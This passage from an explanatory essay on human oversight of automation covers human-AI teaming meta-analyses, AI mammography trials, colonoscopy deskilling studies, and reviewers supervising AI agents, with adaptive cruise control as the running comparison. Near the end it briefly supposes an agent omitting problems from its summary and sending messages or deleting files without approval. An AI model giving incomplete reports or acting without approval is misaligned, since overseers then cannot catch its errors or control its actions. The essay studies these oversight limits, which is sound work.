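If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews and 5% of the birds. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that score with the birds, which they could judge for themselves. With the hotel reviews, they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust a machine that does it.

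The relevant figure for whether a supervised system beats an unaided person is 0.64, which is favourable to the supervised system. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone matters when the AI could do the job alone, which ACC cannot. That comparison is also slightly harsh on the supervised system, because the better performer is chosen after both are measured, so its score may be partly due to luck.

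These are average scores, mostly from ordinary cases. They show little about what happens in a rare and serious failure, like those staged in the ACC experiments.

Learning from experience helps drivers, but most of these experiments also gave people little chance to do it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind this meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case. Combinations of person and AI scored +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the two alone.

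The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback (based on only 24 of the 370 results) and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues think that an explanation helps only if people can find out whether the AI was right. These figures fit the idea that missing feedback makes supervision worse, but none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and the overall difference could still be zero.

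### Screening for cancer

The studies of partial automation include no large randomised trial with a group working without the system, but medicine has one. The Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compared AI-supported reading of breast X-rays with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. About 106,000 women took part.

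*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut radiologists' workload by 44%. False alarms did not increase significantly.

Screening can pick up tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that fewer were missed. A better measure of what readers miss is the number of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the result is good evidence that the AI did not make screening much worse.

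Like a driver using ACC, the radiologists had the advantages of a narrow job and a direct view of the evidence. They also had time to look again, but they did not get quick feedback, because a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear.

Another trial in the same review, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested the AI alone. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. One radiologist with AI therefore found about 6% more than AI alone. Neither result was clearly different from that of two radiologists.

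Using AI may make doctors worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. Budzyń and others (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and looked only at colonoscopies done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

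The fall is unlikely to be chance, but the study had no control group, so differences in patients or season might explain some of it. The doctors may also have started using the software only for certain patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again.

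| Colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Both results are consistent with a modest decline. The Norwegian doctors gave up the software altogether, whereas the Polish centres used it routinely. A doctor who expects help most of the time may be less vigilant when it is missing.

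Whether a decline outweighs the benefit depends on how often the software is on. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 17,604 colonoscopies, found an adenoma detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. If the software raises the rate by those 2.2 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by the 6.0 points seen in the Polish study when it is off, it would have to be on in at least 73% of colonoscopies to raise the average. Even then the gain might matter little, because the software did not increase detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer.

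A colonoscopy is otherwise similar to driving with ACC. The doctor steers the instrument, watches the same picture that the software analyzes and has seconds to notice a polyp. The Polish result therefore raises the question of whether regular ACC users become worse at judging gaps when they drive without it. The short driving experiments could not answer this.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a generative model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as fixing a software bug or preparing a report. The person who assigned the task checks the result or approves some of the steps along the way.

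Evidence on generative AI in general agrees with the older studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found nearly the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

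These averages cover many ways of working with AI, so they do not isolate people supervising an agent. They also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality. A worker who finishes sooner but overlooks a serious mistake can raise one of these scores without lowering the others. The averages therefore do not show how well people catch an agent's errors, and the ACC results bear on that question only as far as the features carry over.

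Adaptive cruise control automates only part of driving, so the driver still has to watch the road to steer. Someone who delegates a whole task has no remaining part that forces them to look at the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger benefits where people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments with divided labour may have differed in other ways.

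Someone reviewing an agent's work usually has more time to act than a driver does. The reviewer can reread a report or run a program's tests before anyone relies on it. That extra time is lost if the agent can send a message or delete files without waiting for approval.

A programmer can check an agent's work directly by reading the code it wrote. Someone who reads only the agent's summary sees only what the agent reported, so an omission is as hard to notice as a gauge that the aid never mentioned.

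A reviewer gets immediate feedback when a program crashes, but a security hole or a wrong figure in a forecast may go unnoticed for months. By then, the reviewer has approved many more results in the same way.

*A narrow job.* This feature is missing altogether. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI gathers information, analyses it, decides and specifies the action, all in one step and in any subject. In the terms of the 2014 meta-analysis, it is well past the boundary where failures seemed to become hardest to handle. Pak and colleagues note that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in limited domains, and they regard it as an open question whether the effects get stronger, weaker or different here. ("Trained" often meant a student with a few minutes'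 practice, so the gap may be smaller than it sounds.)

Most of the missing features push the risk up, while extra time pushes it down. How good a reviewer has to be follows from a simpler version of the break-even condition, since the agent does the whole task:

agent's errors × share the reviewer misses = errors an unaided worker would make.

Skitka's students resisted 35% of wrong instructions. If reviewers caught an agent's errors at that rate, the agent could make at most 1.5 times as many errors as an unaided worker before the supervised work became worse than the unaided worker's. If they caught 90%, it could make ten times as many. The students had only seconds to respond, so a careful reviewer with an afternoon should do better.

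The condition is based on errors per task. If the same worker completes three times as many tasks, errors per task have to fall by two-thirds for total errors to stay the same. Similarly, ACC could add to a tired person's risk if they drive with it instead of resting.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people supervising AI agents. The agents screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even with no mistakes in a sample of 30, the error rate could still be almost 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues also had a model from a different family audit a larger sample, but they warn that different models may make similar errors, which is the covariance problem again. Checks like these can reveal an agent's mistakes, but a team would have to do the same review without agents to show whether it would make fewer.

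A supervised system can't be compared with a person working alone on tasks that people can do only with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method leaves out such tasks. Examples may include a review that updates itself as new papers appear and a job in which one person oversees dozens of agents at once. Without the supervised system, often nobody would do the work, so the useful comparisons are between different ways of supervising the system.
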